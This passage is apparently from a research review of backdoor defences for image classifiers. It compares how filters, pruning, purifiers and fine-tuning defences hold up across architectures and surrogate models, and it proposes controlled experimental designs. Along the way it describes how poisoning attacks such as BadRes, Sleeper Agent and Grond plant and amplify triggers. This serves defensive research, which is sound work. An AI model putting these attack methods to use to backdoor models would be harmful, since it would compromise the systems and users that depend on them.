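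This gives some reason to expect PGRL to keep working when the architecture changes. An attack can be strong on one network and weak on another, as Blended was in the 2025 review, so a defence built only for strong attacks or only for weak ones could fail on a different network. But both components still depend on how the network arranges its features, which the architecture affects.

SCR, the 2026 filtering method described earlier, also kept a high detection rate with other inspecting networks. PGRL's results were stable when the trained model changed, which is a different test, so the two papers don't support each other as closely as their similar wording suggests.

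How widely such claims apply depends on how different the tested networks are. *EmInspector* (2024) detects malicious clients by checking whether their models represent images in suspiciously similar ways, and it lowered the ASR to between 13.58% and 17.71% on all four networks. These consistent results are good evidence about ResNets of different depths but rather weak evidence about anything else, because three of the four networks are ResNets and the fourth is the VGG-19 that had learned poorly and started from an ASR of only 43.99%. For any defence, agreement among several convolutional networks would be similarly weak evidence about transformers.

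### Skip connections as a path for the trigger

Researchers most often attribute differences between architectures to skip connections. A ResNet block outputs F(x) + x, so any trace of the trigger in x reaches the next block even if the layers that compute F discard it. In a plain network such as VGG, the trace is lost if any layer fails to pass it on.

Wu and colleagues looked for this effect with a measure they call the backdoor activation ratio. They show a network equal numbers of clean and triggered images. For each neuron, they find the images that activate it most and calculate the share of those that are triggered. A layer's ratio is the highest share among its neurons. The ratios were fairly stable across attacks and datasets on PreAct-ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-tiny, which both have skip connections. On VGG-19 they varied widely and were sometimes very low, even in the last layers.

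The ratios also followed the ASR closely, but that is roughly what one would expect whatever the cause, because some neurons near the output must respond to any trigger that reliably changes it. The measure shows where a backdoor is active, but skip connections may not be the reason it is there. VGG-19 also differs from the other two networks in many ways besides skip connections, and Wu and colleagues present the explanation as preliminary.

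In *BadRes*, He, Chen and colleagues (2022) also argue that skip connections make a network vulnerable, using an attack on vision transformers, which have these connections too. Their attacker changes one connection from F(x) + x to F(x) − 0.5x to amplify the trigger. Across four datasets, the attack's average ASR on a ViT was 98.05%, against 97.11% for Blended and 91.60% for BadNets. This is weak evidence that ordinary skip connections make a network vulnerable, because the attacker tampered with one and all the networks tested had skip connections.

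Some results suggest the opposite. On MNIST in the 2025 review, WaNet's average ASR was 99.33% on VGG-19, which has no skip connections, and 56.41% on ResNet-18. Comparing ResNet-18 with the original 18-layer version without skip connections would be a cleaner test. If the ASR differed consistently between the two, skip connections would be a much more convincing cause.

### Pruning rules for convolutional channels

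Defences that delete suspicious neurons from a convolutional network usually delete whole channels, each the output of one filter. The rules for choosing channels often rely on features that other networks lack. According to Wu and colleagues, three such defences (ANP, EP and BNP) need information from batch normalisation layers. These layers store each channel's mean and variance over the training data, and these statistics can include traces of the poisoned images. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which is calculated separately for each input and stores no such statistics.

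This mechanism is the best supported of the three because it follows from how the defences work. A rule that uses batch normalisation statistics can't run on a network that has none. Only an experiment can show whether an adapted version would work on a transformer.

Even when a pruning rule runs on another model, its settings may not carry over. Wu and colleagues found that on PreAct-ResNet-18, the pruning settings of ANP, EP and another pruning defence, CLP, very strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. The right amount of pruning also depends on the attack. Against SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave-like pattern, ANP removed 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%, on the same architecture. Pruning VGG-19 with a threshold copied from ResNet-18 could easily remove too little of the backdoor or too much of the network.

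### Patch processing in vision transformers

A vision transformer processes an image as patches, so a small trigger may fall within just one patch, while a blended trigger covers them all. *BadRes* suggests that this makes transformers somewhat resistant to local triggers, because attention to the whole image can mask them.

Their evidence is that the ASR of BadNets on a ViT fell from 95.57% on CIFAR-100 to 86.80% on Food-101 and 84.28% on an ImageNet subset. They attribute the fall to higher-resolution images, in which the trigger occupies a smaller share. But they resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and used a 16 by 16 trigger, so in every dataset it covered about 0.5% of the image, the area of a single patch. Something else must explain the differences, and one possible cause is that the ImageNet subset had only 10,000 training images.

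The 2025 review shows no sign of such resistance either. On ImageNet-1K, BadNets had an average ASR of 79.85% on ViT-B/16 and 79.66% on ResNet-18. The high ASR of Blended on CIFAR-100 fits the idea that transformers pick up patterns spread across the image, but the likely difference in pre-training is an equally good explanation.

Abad and colleagues conclude that transformers need defences that exploit global patterns, whereas convolutional networks benefit from defences based on local regions or parameters. Their results show that many defences do worse on the transformer, but don't establish that patch processing is the reason. A simple first test would be to compare a trigger placed inside one patch with the same trigger straddling four.

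### Choosing a small set of target models

Adding networks at random is an inefficient way to test whether a defence generalises. It is better to write down what the defence relies on and choose a target that lacks it or has it in a different form:

| What the defence relies on | A useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation statistics | VGG-19 with and without batch normalisation |
| Skip connections | ResNet-18 and the same network without them |
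| Convolutional channels or local regions | ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 |
| A fixed point at which to divide the network | ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 |
| The order in which the network learns clean and poisoned images | The same network trained from scratch and from pre-trained weights |

The first two comparisons change one property and leave the rest of the network nearly the same, so a difference in the result has a fairly clear cause. Comparing ResNet-18 with a transformer is a more demanding test, but a failure could have many causes. Testing ConvNeXt-tiny as well can narrow them down, because it has convolutions and skip connections like a ResNet but normally uses layer normalisation like a transformer. If a defence works on ResNet-18 but fails on both ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, normalisation is a more likely cause than attention.

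Defences that fine-tune the model should be tested on models that differ in how closely they fit their training data. In one case that Wu and colleagues examined, a backdoored PreAct-ResNet-18 already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, and fine-tuning hardly changed how its neurons responded. When a higher poisoning rate had reduced this accuracy to 92%, fine-tuning changed the neurons' responses much more and mitigated the backdoor. Wu and colleagues think that fine-tuning changes a model little when the model already fits the clean images. If they are right, a larger network that fits its training data more closely could be harder to clean, so it would be worth testing both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 even though they belong to the same family.

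A reasonable minimum for testing a general-purpose defence is ResNet-18 for comparison with earlier work, VGG-19 for a network without skip connections, and ViT-B/16 for one without convolutional blocks. Each should reach a normal clean accuracy before the attack, which the VGG-19 in *EmInspector* did not. Each should also learn the backdoor well enough for the defence to have something to remove. If the defence can't run on one of these networks, researchers should report that in the results table rather than omit the network.

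*BackdoorBench* covers PreAct-ResNet-18, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, and offers poisoned datasets and trained models for download by architecture, attack and poisoning rate. An experimenter can use these to test a defence that repairs trained models on all four architectures without training any backdoored networks.

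## When the defender uses a surrogate

Attackers use surrogates to predict how a target model will learn. Defenders more often use them to examine something they don't trust, such as a dataset from an outside source or a model they can only query.

### Filtering a dataset and retraining

A defender who filters a suspect dataset goes through these steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the whole dataset, including any poisoned samples.
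2. Use the surrogate to give every training sample a suspicion score.
3. Remove the samples whose scores exceed a threshold.
4. Train the target model from scratch on the remaining samples.
5. Measure ASR and clean accuracy on the target model.

After step 3, an experimenter can report two detection scores without using the target model. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the filter removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it removes.

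The defender deliberately trains the surrogate on the poisoned data. A network that has learned a backdoor usually represents poisoned samples differently from clean ones, and the filter uses that difference to detect them. A surrogate that did not learn the backdoor would be safer to deploy but probably less useful for filtering.

### What the surrogate contributes

Spectral Signatures, a defence from 2018, uses only the surrogate's internal representation of each image. Within each class, it finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the images that lie farthest out along it, assuming that the trigger causes much of this variation. In the tests by Abad and colleagues, it often preserved clean accuracy but didn't lower the ASR.

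In Confusion Training (2023), the defender trains the surrogate with added clean images that have random wrong labels. These labels contradict what the surrogate would learn from ordinary images, so it fails to fit the clean samples, but it can still learn the link between the trigger and the target class. The defender then removes the samples that the surrogate still fits. The surrogate is a poor classifier by design, so it couldn't also serve as the target model.

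SCR, the filtering method by Yang and colleagues, takes its representations from the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-18. For an image with representation h, it calculates the residual

r = h − Σ αⱼ hⱼ

where the hⱼ are the representations of trusted images with the same label. The weights αⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1. SCR chooses them separately for each image to make r as small as possible, with a penalty that discourages relying on a few trusted images. A clean aeroplane should resemble some mixture of other aeroplanes, so whatever the mixture can't reproduce may come from a trigger.

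Unusual clean images also leave large residuals, so SCR looks for a direction that many residuals in a class share. It flags images only in classes whose shared shift is far larger than typical. When Yang and colleagues used the size of the residual instead of its direction, recall on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.87% to 15.97%. When they skipped the comparison between classes, the false-positive rate rose from 0.43% to 56.22%. That comparison assumes a single target class, and they leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

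These three methods depend on how the surrogate responds to the poisoned data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a surrogate that never trains on the suspect dataset. It trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together, then uses it to compare each suspect image with 22 expert-checked images, 20 clean and two poisoned. An image's score is the similarity-weighted share of poisoned images among the 22, and the filter removes images that score at least 0.5. The drawback is that the defender must already have found two poisoned samples.

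Han and colleagues tested several filters on CIFAR-10, each time training a new ResNet-18 on the images the filter kept. All the attacks were clean-label and poisoned 1% of the training set. The "Wicked" attacks put a fixed trigger on target-class images chosen with Nguyen and colleagues' selection method. SPECTRE is a later refinement of Spectral Signatures.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR after SPECTRE | ASR after Confusion Training | ASR after SAGE |
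|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.20% | 12.35% | 9.87% | 13.10% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.70% | 89.59% | 80.65% | 27.20% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.83% | 56.08% | 56.75% | 46.20% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.72% | 76.13% | 76.12% | 34.00% |

SPECTRE and Confusion Training worked well against Narcissus but had little or no effect on Wicked-BadNets. Han and colleagues give removal counts only for other attacks, so it isn't clear whether these filters missed most of the Wicked-BadNets samples or removed most of them but left enough to plant the backdoor.

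Another filter, FLARE, had the lowest ASRs on the three Wicked attacks, between 6.99% and 10.23%. But the retrained models' clean accuracy was only 46–55%, so few people would want to use them.

### SCR's retraining experiment

Besides the control that removes as many images from each class at random, Yang and colleagues used a second one, in which they removed exactly the poisoned samples. This is possible only in an experiment. These are the mean ASRs after retraining:

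| Images removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 93.56% | 66.52% | 59.59% |
| All poisoned samples and nothing else | 1.11% | 0.20% | 1.12% |
| Images that SCR flagged | 0.54% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

Overall clean accuracy after SCR was within 0.4 points of that of a model trained on the original, unpoisoned dataset.

The random control is especially informative on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The attacks in the main comparison all had ASRs above 80% before any defence, so removing that many images at random apparently weakened them too. Comparing SCR only with an undefended model would credit SCR with this part of the drop. On CIFAR-100, SCR lowered ASR by about 66 points more than random removal did.

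The ASR after perfect removal measures how often a model without a backdoor assigns triggered images to the target class. SCR's slightly lower ASR doesn't make it better than perfect removal. SCR removes images only from classes it finds suspicious, so most of its false positives probably come from the target class. Its average false-positive rate of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 amounts to nearly 1,000 clean images, or about a fifth of a class if they all come from one. A model trained on fewer examples of the target class may predict that class less often, with or without a trigger.

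Accuracy on the target class gives this explanation some support, since it was 92.95% after SCR and 95.26% after perfect removal. But the model trained on the original clean dataset reached only 92.80%, so the difference may be noise.

When classes are small, even a low false-positive rate can mean losing much of a class. On CIFAR-100, SCR's rate of 0.43% is about 215 images, and each class has 500. If the false positives all come from the target class, SCR removes about 43% of it. Accuracy on that class was 86.33%, compared with 89.89% after perfect removal. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy on the target class as well as overall accuracy, as Yang and colleagues do.

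One of Han and colleagues' experiments shows why the random control is needed. It used gradient matching, a triggerless attack that tries to get one chosen image misclassified. A filter called Deep k-NN, which compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, removed an average of 225 images, including only 39 of the 500 poisoned ones, but the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.86% to 90.07%. Removing less than 0.5% of the training set is unlikely to lower accuracy by nearly five points, so the retrained models probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way. Retraining after random removal would show how much of the 85-point drop in attack success was due to that difference.

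### When the filter and the target have different architectures

Yang and colleagues retrained only ResNet-18, the same architecture as their filter, so their attack success rate of 0.54% doesn't show what would happen if a ResNet-18 filtered the training data for a VGG or a vision transformer.

In one such test, Han and colleagues filtered Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and trained a VGG-16 on the remaining images. The filter found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. They suggest that the attack needs a large share of its poisoned images to work. But each rate comes from 20 trials, so the fall is from six successes to two, which could easily be chance. The attack was again triggerless, so the result is also weak evidence about backdoors.

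A more direct test would be to filter a dataset once and then train several architectures on what remains. Each architecture would need its own random-removal and perfect-removal baselines, since both can change with the architecture.

### Why detection scores don't settle the ASR

Suppose a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images contains 500 poisoned ones. A filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate removes 450 of the poisoned images and 990 of the 49,500 clean ones. The target model then trains on the remaining 48,560 images, of which 50 are poisoned.

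How much harm those 50 can do depends on the attack. Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent with different numbers of poisoned images, which gives a rough idea of what different levels of recall might leave behind:

| Recall | Poisoned images left | Sleeper Agent's ASR with that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 85.27% |
| 80% | 100 | 49.76% |
| 90% | 50 | 24.71% |

On these figures, raising recall from 80% to 90% would halve the remaining ASR. The same increase might make little difference against other attacks, since 25 images were enough for dirty-label BadNets and 20 for *Checkerboard*. A filter with 90% recall could therefore leave a weak backdoor or a very effective one, depending on the attack.

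The Sleeper Agent figures are only a guide, because the attacker crafted the poisoned images separately for each set size. The attack aligns the average gradient of the whole set with the attacker's aim, so the perturbations work together. Fifty images left over from a set of 500 may have a different average gradient, so they could be less effective than 50 images crafted as a set.

The images that a filter misses are the ones it rates least suspicious using the surrogate, so they aren't a random sample either. Some may be rated harmless because they contribute little to the backdoor, in which case the ASR would be lower than the table suggests. Others may be effective but hard to distinguish from clean images using that surrogate, and a target with another architecture might still learn the backdoor from them.

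An experimenter can separate these effects by training the target on three versions of the dataset that share the same clean images. One contains the 50 images that the filter missed, another contains 50 chosen at random from the original 500, and the third contains 50 crafted as a set.

Averages over attacks can also hide failures. On Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues measured an average recall of 87.00% for Confusion Training. It found at least 99% of the poisoned samples in seven of the nine attacks, but none in BAAT, a clean-label attack that uses image attributes as triggers.

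### Copying a model that the defender can only query

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, copied a model using only its outputs, to defend against adversarial examples, not backdoors. They sent images to a ResNet-34 and trained a ResNet-18 to minimise

Σ |tᵢ − aᵢ|

where tᵢ is the original model's score for class i and aᵢ is the copy's score. With 20 million queries, equivalent to 400 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, the copy reached a clean accuracy of 93.01%, against 93.15% for the original. When they used CIFAR10.1, a similar dataset with a slightly different distribution, the copy reached only 89.07%.

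Two models with similar accuracy can still classify individual images differently. The ResNet-34 misclassified 6.85% of the test images and its copy misclassified 6.99%. If their mistakes were on entirely different images, their predictions would differ on 13.84% of the test set. An experimenter who uses a copy in place of the original should measure how often the two models' predictions match, separately for clean and triggered images.

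A copy made for inspection has to keep the original's backdoor. Li, Wu and colleagues instead turn their copy into a protected classifier that replaces the original, so it would be better if the copy lost the backdoor. Ordinary queries contain no trigger, so the copy may well not learn the backdoor, but their experiments included no backdoored models and so can't confirm this.

The surrogate's training data can also make a defence look more successful than it is. Against one class of adversarial attacks, the defence lowered the attacks' success rate by nearly 10%, both on the original model and on a surrogate made with CIFAR-10. On a surrogate made with CIFAR10.1, the rate fell below 50%. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the datasets may have made the attack less effective. If so, much of the improvement came from the surrogate's data rather than the added protection.

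### Training a purifier on substitute data

In *BDFirewall*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to remove the trigger from each input before it reaches the model. Their purifier needs no copy of the target model, but the defender needs images similar to those the target will receive. The defender adds invented triggers to these images and trains networks to remove them. One network locates visible patches, another fills in the gaps left by removing them, and a third estimates patterns blended across the whole image so that the defender can subtract them. A final step adds light noise to disrupt faint triggers, then cleans up the image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

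The defence doesn't use the target's architecture, so it should work on many different networks. In tests with seven attacks on two PreAct-ResNets, a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, the attack success rate after purification was at most 6.89%.

Changing the data had a larger effect. By default, the purifier and the target model both learned from CIFAR-10. When Li, Zhu and colleagues trained the purifier on CIFAR-100 instead, the average ASR across 11 attacks rose by 1.14 points and clean accuracy fell by 5.31 points. The loss of accuracy is more serious. Average clean accuracy was about 92.0% without the defence, 87.7% with the default purifier and 82.4% with the CIFAR-100 purifier, so the substitute data more than doubled the accuracy lost to the defence.

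Although the average rise in ASR is small, the ASR for SIG, the clean-label attack with a wave-like trigger, rose from 1.95% to 8.41%. This accounts for more than half of the total increase across the 11 attacks. Li, Zhu and colleagues explain that the network that separates blended patterns from the image has to learn what clean images look like. For WaNet, the ASR fell from 2.77% to 1.23%.

CIFAR-100 is a fairly easy substitute for CIFAR-10 because its images are also small photographs of everyday things, though its classes are different. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the purifier would perform if, for example, a defender trained it on ordinary photographs and used it on medical scans.

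### Whether auxiliary models are worth the cost

In their survey, Abad and colleagues call for defences that don't rely on auxiliary models, meaning models the defender needs besides the one being protected. They object that defenders often have to train these models from scratch, which may be unrealistic for large networks or datasets. As alternatives, they suggest feature maps (the outputs of a network's internal layers) or new samples from the same distribution as the training data.

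This is reasonable advice for a defender who has a finished model, but a defender who has only a dataset needs a network to produce feature maps. Abad and colleagues also want more research on defences that act before or during training. The pre-training defences in their survey appear to use auxiliary models more than any other resource, so it would be hard to follow both recommendations fully.

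Filtering with a surrogate of the same size as the target roughly doubles the compute needed for training. That may be acceptable for a public dataset, since one round of filtering can serve everyone who later trains on it, but it is harder to justify for someone who will train only one large network. A small surrogate such as a ResNet-18 would add much less compute to the training of a large transformer. However, the filter and the target differ most in this case, and the retraining experiments described here didn't test this pairing on backdoors.

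Reusing a surrogate can save more time. Han and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to train theirs and four minutes to filter a dataset of 50,000 images. They used the same surrogate for every attack and for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) consider *BDFirewall* impractical for defenders who have no clean data for the task, since it needs some to set its thresholds. Their purifier blurs each image and then restores it with a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, guided by a second model that recognises what the image shows. It needs no clean task data, but it relies on large auxiliary models trained by other people, and Yu and colleagues have to assume that the recognition model has no backdoor.

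Abad and colleagues also recommend reporting a defence's running time alongside the time needed without it, on the same hardware. If the defence uses a surrogate, the running time should include training the surrogate, with a note of how many datasets or target models can share it.

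## Separating the defence's effect from the surrogate's, and reporting both

A mismatched surrogate can lower the ASR before anyone applies a defence. An experimenter who tests a defence only with that surrogate may credit the defence with the whole drop.

Suppose someone uses a ResNet-18 to make poisoned images, trains a MobileNetV2 on them with a new defence, and measures an ASR of 20%. Without the defence, the same images would have given an ASR of 29% on MobileNetV2, so the defence lowered it by nine percentage points. Comparing the 20% with the 73% reported for MobileNetV2 in the paper that introduced the attack would put the reduction at 53 points, but that paper's images were made on another MobileNetV2.

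This mistake is easy to make because, as Abad and colleagues found, many papers on defences omit the figure that would expose it, the ASR without a defence. Readers then have to take that figure from elsewhere, often the attack's own paper, where the surrogate may have matched the target.

### The four-cell design

The solution is to vary the surrogate and the defence separately, which gives four cells for each target model:

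| Surrogate | Defence off | Defence on | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (MobileNetV2) | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
| Mismatched (ResNet-18) | 29% | 20% | 9 points |

The two undefended figures are close to the results for Sleeper Agent on MobileNetV2, and the two defended figures are invented. All four cells use the same target architecture, training settings, classes, trigger patch and number of poisoned images. The two cells in each row also use the same poisoned images, so only the defence changes between them.

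The naive calculation compares opposite corners of the table, 73% and 20%. The 53-point drop could be split into 44 points for the mismatch and nine for the defence, or into 38 for the defence and 15 for the mismatch. Neither split is more correct, because the defence removes less when the mismatch has already weakened the attack. It is better to report both rows than to divide the drop between the two causes.

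Each cell answers a different question:

- Matched, defence off: does the attack work when the attacker knows the architecture? If not, the experiment can't show much about the defence.
- Mismatched, defence off: how much could an attacker who guessed the wrong architecture achieve against an unprotected model?
- Matched, defence on: how much of the attack remains when the attacker is well informed? This is near the worst case for the defender, but the attacker still lacks the target's exact weights and hasn't adapted to the defence.
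- Mismatched, defence on: how much remains when the attacker is uninformed?

When a mismatched surrogate weakens the attack, the defence looks better if judged by the final ASR but worse if judged by the drop in ASR. In the mismatched row, the final ASR is 20%, compared with 35% in the matched row, but the drop is only nine points, compared with 38. A paper that reports only the final ASR will therefore tend to overrate its defence. The bias reverses when the mismatched surrogate is the better one, as GoogLeNet was for Narcissus on EfficientNet-B0.

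When a defence such as a filter uses its own surrogate, that surrogate is a third factor. If the experimenter changes the attacker's and the defender's surrogates at the same time, they can't tell which change affected the results.

### Floors and ceilings

An ASR will rarely fall far below the rate at which a clean model assigns triggered images to the target class. If that rate is 5% in the example, a defence can remove at most 68 points in the matched row and 24 in the mismatched one. It removed 38 points (56% of the possible fall) in the matched row and nine (38%) in the mismatched one. The defence still did better in the matched row, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw point falls.

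If the mismatched, defended ASR were 14% instead of 20%, the defence would lower the ASR by 38 points for the informed attacker and 15 points for the other, but by about 52% for both. Someone could reasonably describe the defence as much more effective against the informed attacker, using the point reductions, or as equally effective against both, using the percentage reductions. Reporting all four ASRs lets readers calculate either measure.

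When undefended ASRs are close to 100%, differences between surrogates are hard to see, as in the LADDER experiment. A defence may also weaken a very strong backdoor considerably while hardly changing the ASR. A lower poisoning rate helps with both problems.

### Sleeper Agent's defence tests

For a sense of scale, Souri and colleagues tested several defences against Sleeper Agent on ResNet-18, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a matched surrogate:

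| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.16% | – |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% | 15.5 points |
| STRIP | 62.68% | 92.23% | 22.6 points |
| Adversarial training | 52.83% | 88.63% | 32.4 points |
| Spectral Signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% | 48.1 points |
| Activation Clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% | 70.1 points |
| DPSGD | 13.14% | 70.00% | 72.1 points |

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. STRIP superimposes other images on each test input and rejects the input if the model's prediction stays too certain. Adversarial training adds training images that are altered to fool the model. Activation Clustering removes training images whose internal representations look anomalous. DPSGD limits how much any single image can influence the weights.

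Changing the surrogate had an effect of similar size. With a VGG11 surrogate and no defence, the ASR on the same ResNet-18 target fell by 27.8 points to 57.47%, a larger drop than mixup or STRIP caused. On MobileNetV2, a mismatched surrogate lowered the ASR by about 44 points, nearly as much as Spectral Signatures did on ResNet-18.

A composite score doesn't solve the problem. On the defence effectiveness rate from *BackdoorBench*, a defence that does nothing should score 0.5. But if an experimenter tested the same defence with the VGG11 images and compared the result with the matched baseline, it would score about 0.64, assuming clean accuracy stayed the same.

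The table also shows why ASR should be reported with clean accuracy. DPSGD has the lowest ASR, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70%, which few people would accept. Similarly, the pruning defence ANP reduced ASR to 17.77% only at a setting where clean accuracy was 50.47%. Yet in the survey by Abad and colleagues, only about 48% of defences at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences came with clean accuracy figures.

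All these defence results are for images made with a matched surrogate. Souri and colleagues don't report how the defences perform on images made with a mismatched one, so we don't know whether Spectral Signatures would also lower the 57.47% by 48 points or by much less.

### An experiment that varied both

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give results for all four cells in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Their attack, Grond, uses as its trigger a faint pattern designed to make a surrogate assign any image to the target class. For each target model, they made one trigger on the target's own architecture and another on a ResNet-18. They then poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, leaving the labels correct.

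They tested three defences that fine-tune the finished model on a small set of clean images. FT-SAM uses an optimiser that reduces unusually large weights. I-BAU searches for perturbations that mislead the model and trains the model to resist them. FST moves the model's internal features away from those it learned with the backdoor. These are the ASRs:

| Target | Surrogate | No defence | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST |
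|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 90.10% | 95.14% | 76.51% | 90.58% |
| VGG16 | ResNet-18 | 95.31% | 78.42% | 14.53% | 92.68% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | 81.07% | 16.91% | 54.76% | 71.29% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | 95.62% | 23.88% | 48.14% | 88.94% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 | 92.61% | 71.17% | 92.13% | 68.72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-18 | 96.23% | 71.07% | 95.41% | 97.67% |
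| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 96.24% | 90.14% | 97.21% | 97.29% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 91.83% | 2.17% | 91.67% | 3.82% |

The attacker in this experiment controls the training, adjusts the weights to make the backdoor harder to remove, and supplies the finished model. This attacker knows the target's architecture, so the ResNet-18 rows don't represent an uninformed attacker who can only poison data. The rows do show how much the origin of the trigger can matter when everything else stays the same.

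Without a defence, the choice of surrogate seems to matter little. The ResNet-18 trigger did better than the matched one on three of the four targets, and was only about four points worse on InceptionNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network with large filters. Someone who checked only the undefended ASRs would conclude that ResNet-18 was a good surrogate.

On InceptionNeXt-Tiny, FT-SAM lowered the ASR by 90 points with the ResNet-18 trigger but by only six with the matched one, and it didn't reduce clean accuracy in either case. The defence effectiveness rate would be 0.95 in the first test, which is almost perfect, and 0.53 in the second, which is barely better than doing nothing.

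In the invented MobileNetV2 example, the surrogate mismatch weakened the attack before the defence was applied. Here, by contrast, the undefended ASR stayed high, but the attack was much easier to defend against. So when the surrogate is mismatched, a high undefended ASR is not enough to show that the defence was tested fairly.

The mismatch didn't always favour the defence. After FST on EfficientNet-B0, the ASR was 97.67% with the ResNet-18 trigger and 68.72% with the matched one. The remaining ASR was higher with the matched surrogate in seven of the 12 combinations of target and defence, though in one of the seven by only 0.1 points. The average remaining ASR was higher with matched surrogates for all three defences (68% against 44% for FT-SAM, 80% against 62% for I-BAU and 82% against 71% for FST), but a few large gaps account for most of the difference.

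### Why the InceptionNeXt results differ

Xu and colleagues suggest that InceptionNeXt-Tiny's large filters make the trigger transfer less easily from ResNet-18. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why the undefended ASR was still 91.83%, or why I-BAU had no effect on it. The mismatch would have to have made the backdoor easier for only some defences to remove.

The matched trigger might also work without a backdoor. It was designed to fool a clean InceptionNeXt-Tiny, so it might also fool one from which FT-SAM had removed the backdoor. In that case, the remaining 90.14% would partly measure the trigger's effect on any network of this type, and FT-SAM would have done better than it appears to have done in the table. Measuring the ASR of both triggers on a clean InceptionNeXt-Tiny would test this.

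Some evidence from other networks counts against this second explanation. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to small perturbations, so it should weaken a trigger that works only by fooling clean models. Grond's ASR after adversarial training was still 89.69% on ResNet-18, 85.78% on VGG16 and 64.30% on DenseNet-121. This suggests those networks had real backdoors, but the test didn't include InceptionNeXt-Tiny.

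Chance could also be responsible, since each figure in the table is a single value with no error estimate. If FT-SAM and FST started from the same backdoored network, one unusual training run could explain the low ASRs after both, so neither result would independently confirm the other. The most useful next step would be to repeat the experiment with several independently trained networks.

### Controls for the defence itself

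Even with a matched surrogate, the fall in ASR may not come from the new part of the defence. Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning on ResNet-18, which provides a comparison for FT-SAM. Against WaNet, FT-SAM lowered the ASR from 99.37% to 1.03%, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.99%, so the special optimiser added nothing to the reduction. Against Blended, ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 99.61% and FT-SAM left 1.73%, so the optimiser accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

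The right control depends on the defence. For a filter, it is removing the same number of images at random, and for a fine-tuning method, it is ordinary fine-tuning on the same images for the same number of steps. This control adds a third column to the four-cell design.

Experimenters should also apply the defence when the training data contains no poison, as Abad and colleagues recommend. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, their four networks had an average clean accuracy of 39.6% after I-BAU, compared with about 80% without a defence. At poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, I-BAU's average ASR was about 25% and its clean accuracy stayed close to 39%. The defence, run with its default settings, therefore caused the loss of accuracy, and the poisoned data contributed little.

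### Adaptive attacks need a suitable surrogate too

All the tests so far use attacks that ignore the defence. An adaptive attack better shows how the defence would perform once attackers know about it. Abad and colleagues report that about 58% of the surveyed defence papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Yet they say in their introduction that defences are "almost never" tested this way, which is hard to reconcile with their count.

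An adaptive attacker usually needs a surrogate model on which to design the attack. If the attack fails, the defence may be strong, or the surrogate may have been a poor substitute for the defended model. Even a surrogate with the same architecture can be a poor substitute if the attacker trained it without the defence.

In research on adversarial examples, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*) altered test images to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. Images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the defended network 0.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for images made on the defended network itself. An evaluation that used only the ordinary surrogate would have made the defence look almost perfect, even though the surrogate had the same architecture as the defended network.

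The 32.2% is higher than a realistic attacker could expect, because it requires access to the target's exact weights. The experiment also involved no poisoning, so the size of the gap may be very different for backdoors. But the same problem can arise whenever a defence changes how the target trains. A test of such a defence should let the adaptive attacker train the surrogate with the defence too.

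The choice of surrogate can also make an attack appear to transfer unusually well. Wang and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes the image in many small steps, with a looser limit of 16/255. Images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average. Images made on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled the same three networks 78.3% of the time on average, or 78.5% with a fourth ordinary network included.

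Wang and colleagues conclude that tests with such a loose limit can overestimate how much of an attack's success comes from weaknesses the networks share. The high success rate is real, but the attack method can't explain it, because the method was the same in both cases. For backdoor experiments, "mismatched" is therefore too vague a description of a surrogate, because a defence may face a weak attack from one mismatched surrogate and a strong attack from another.

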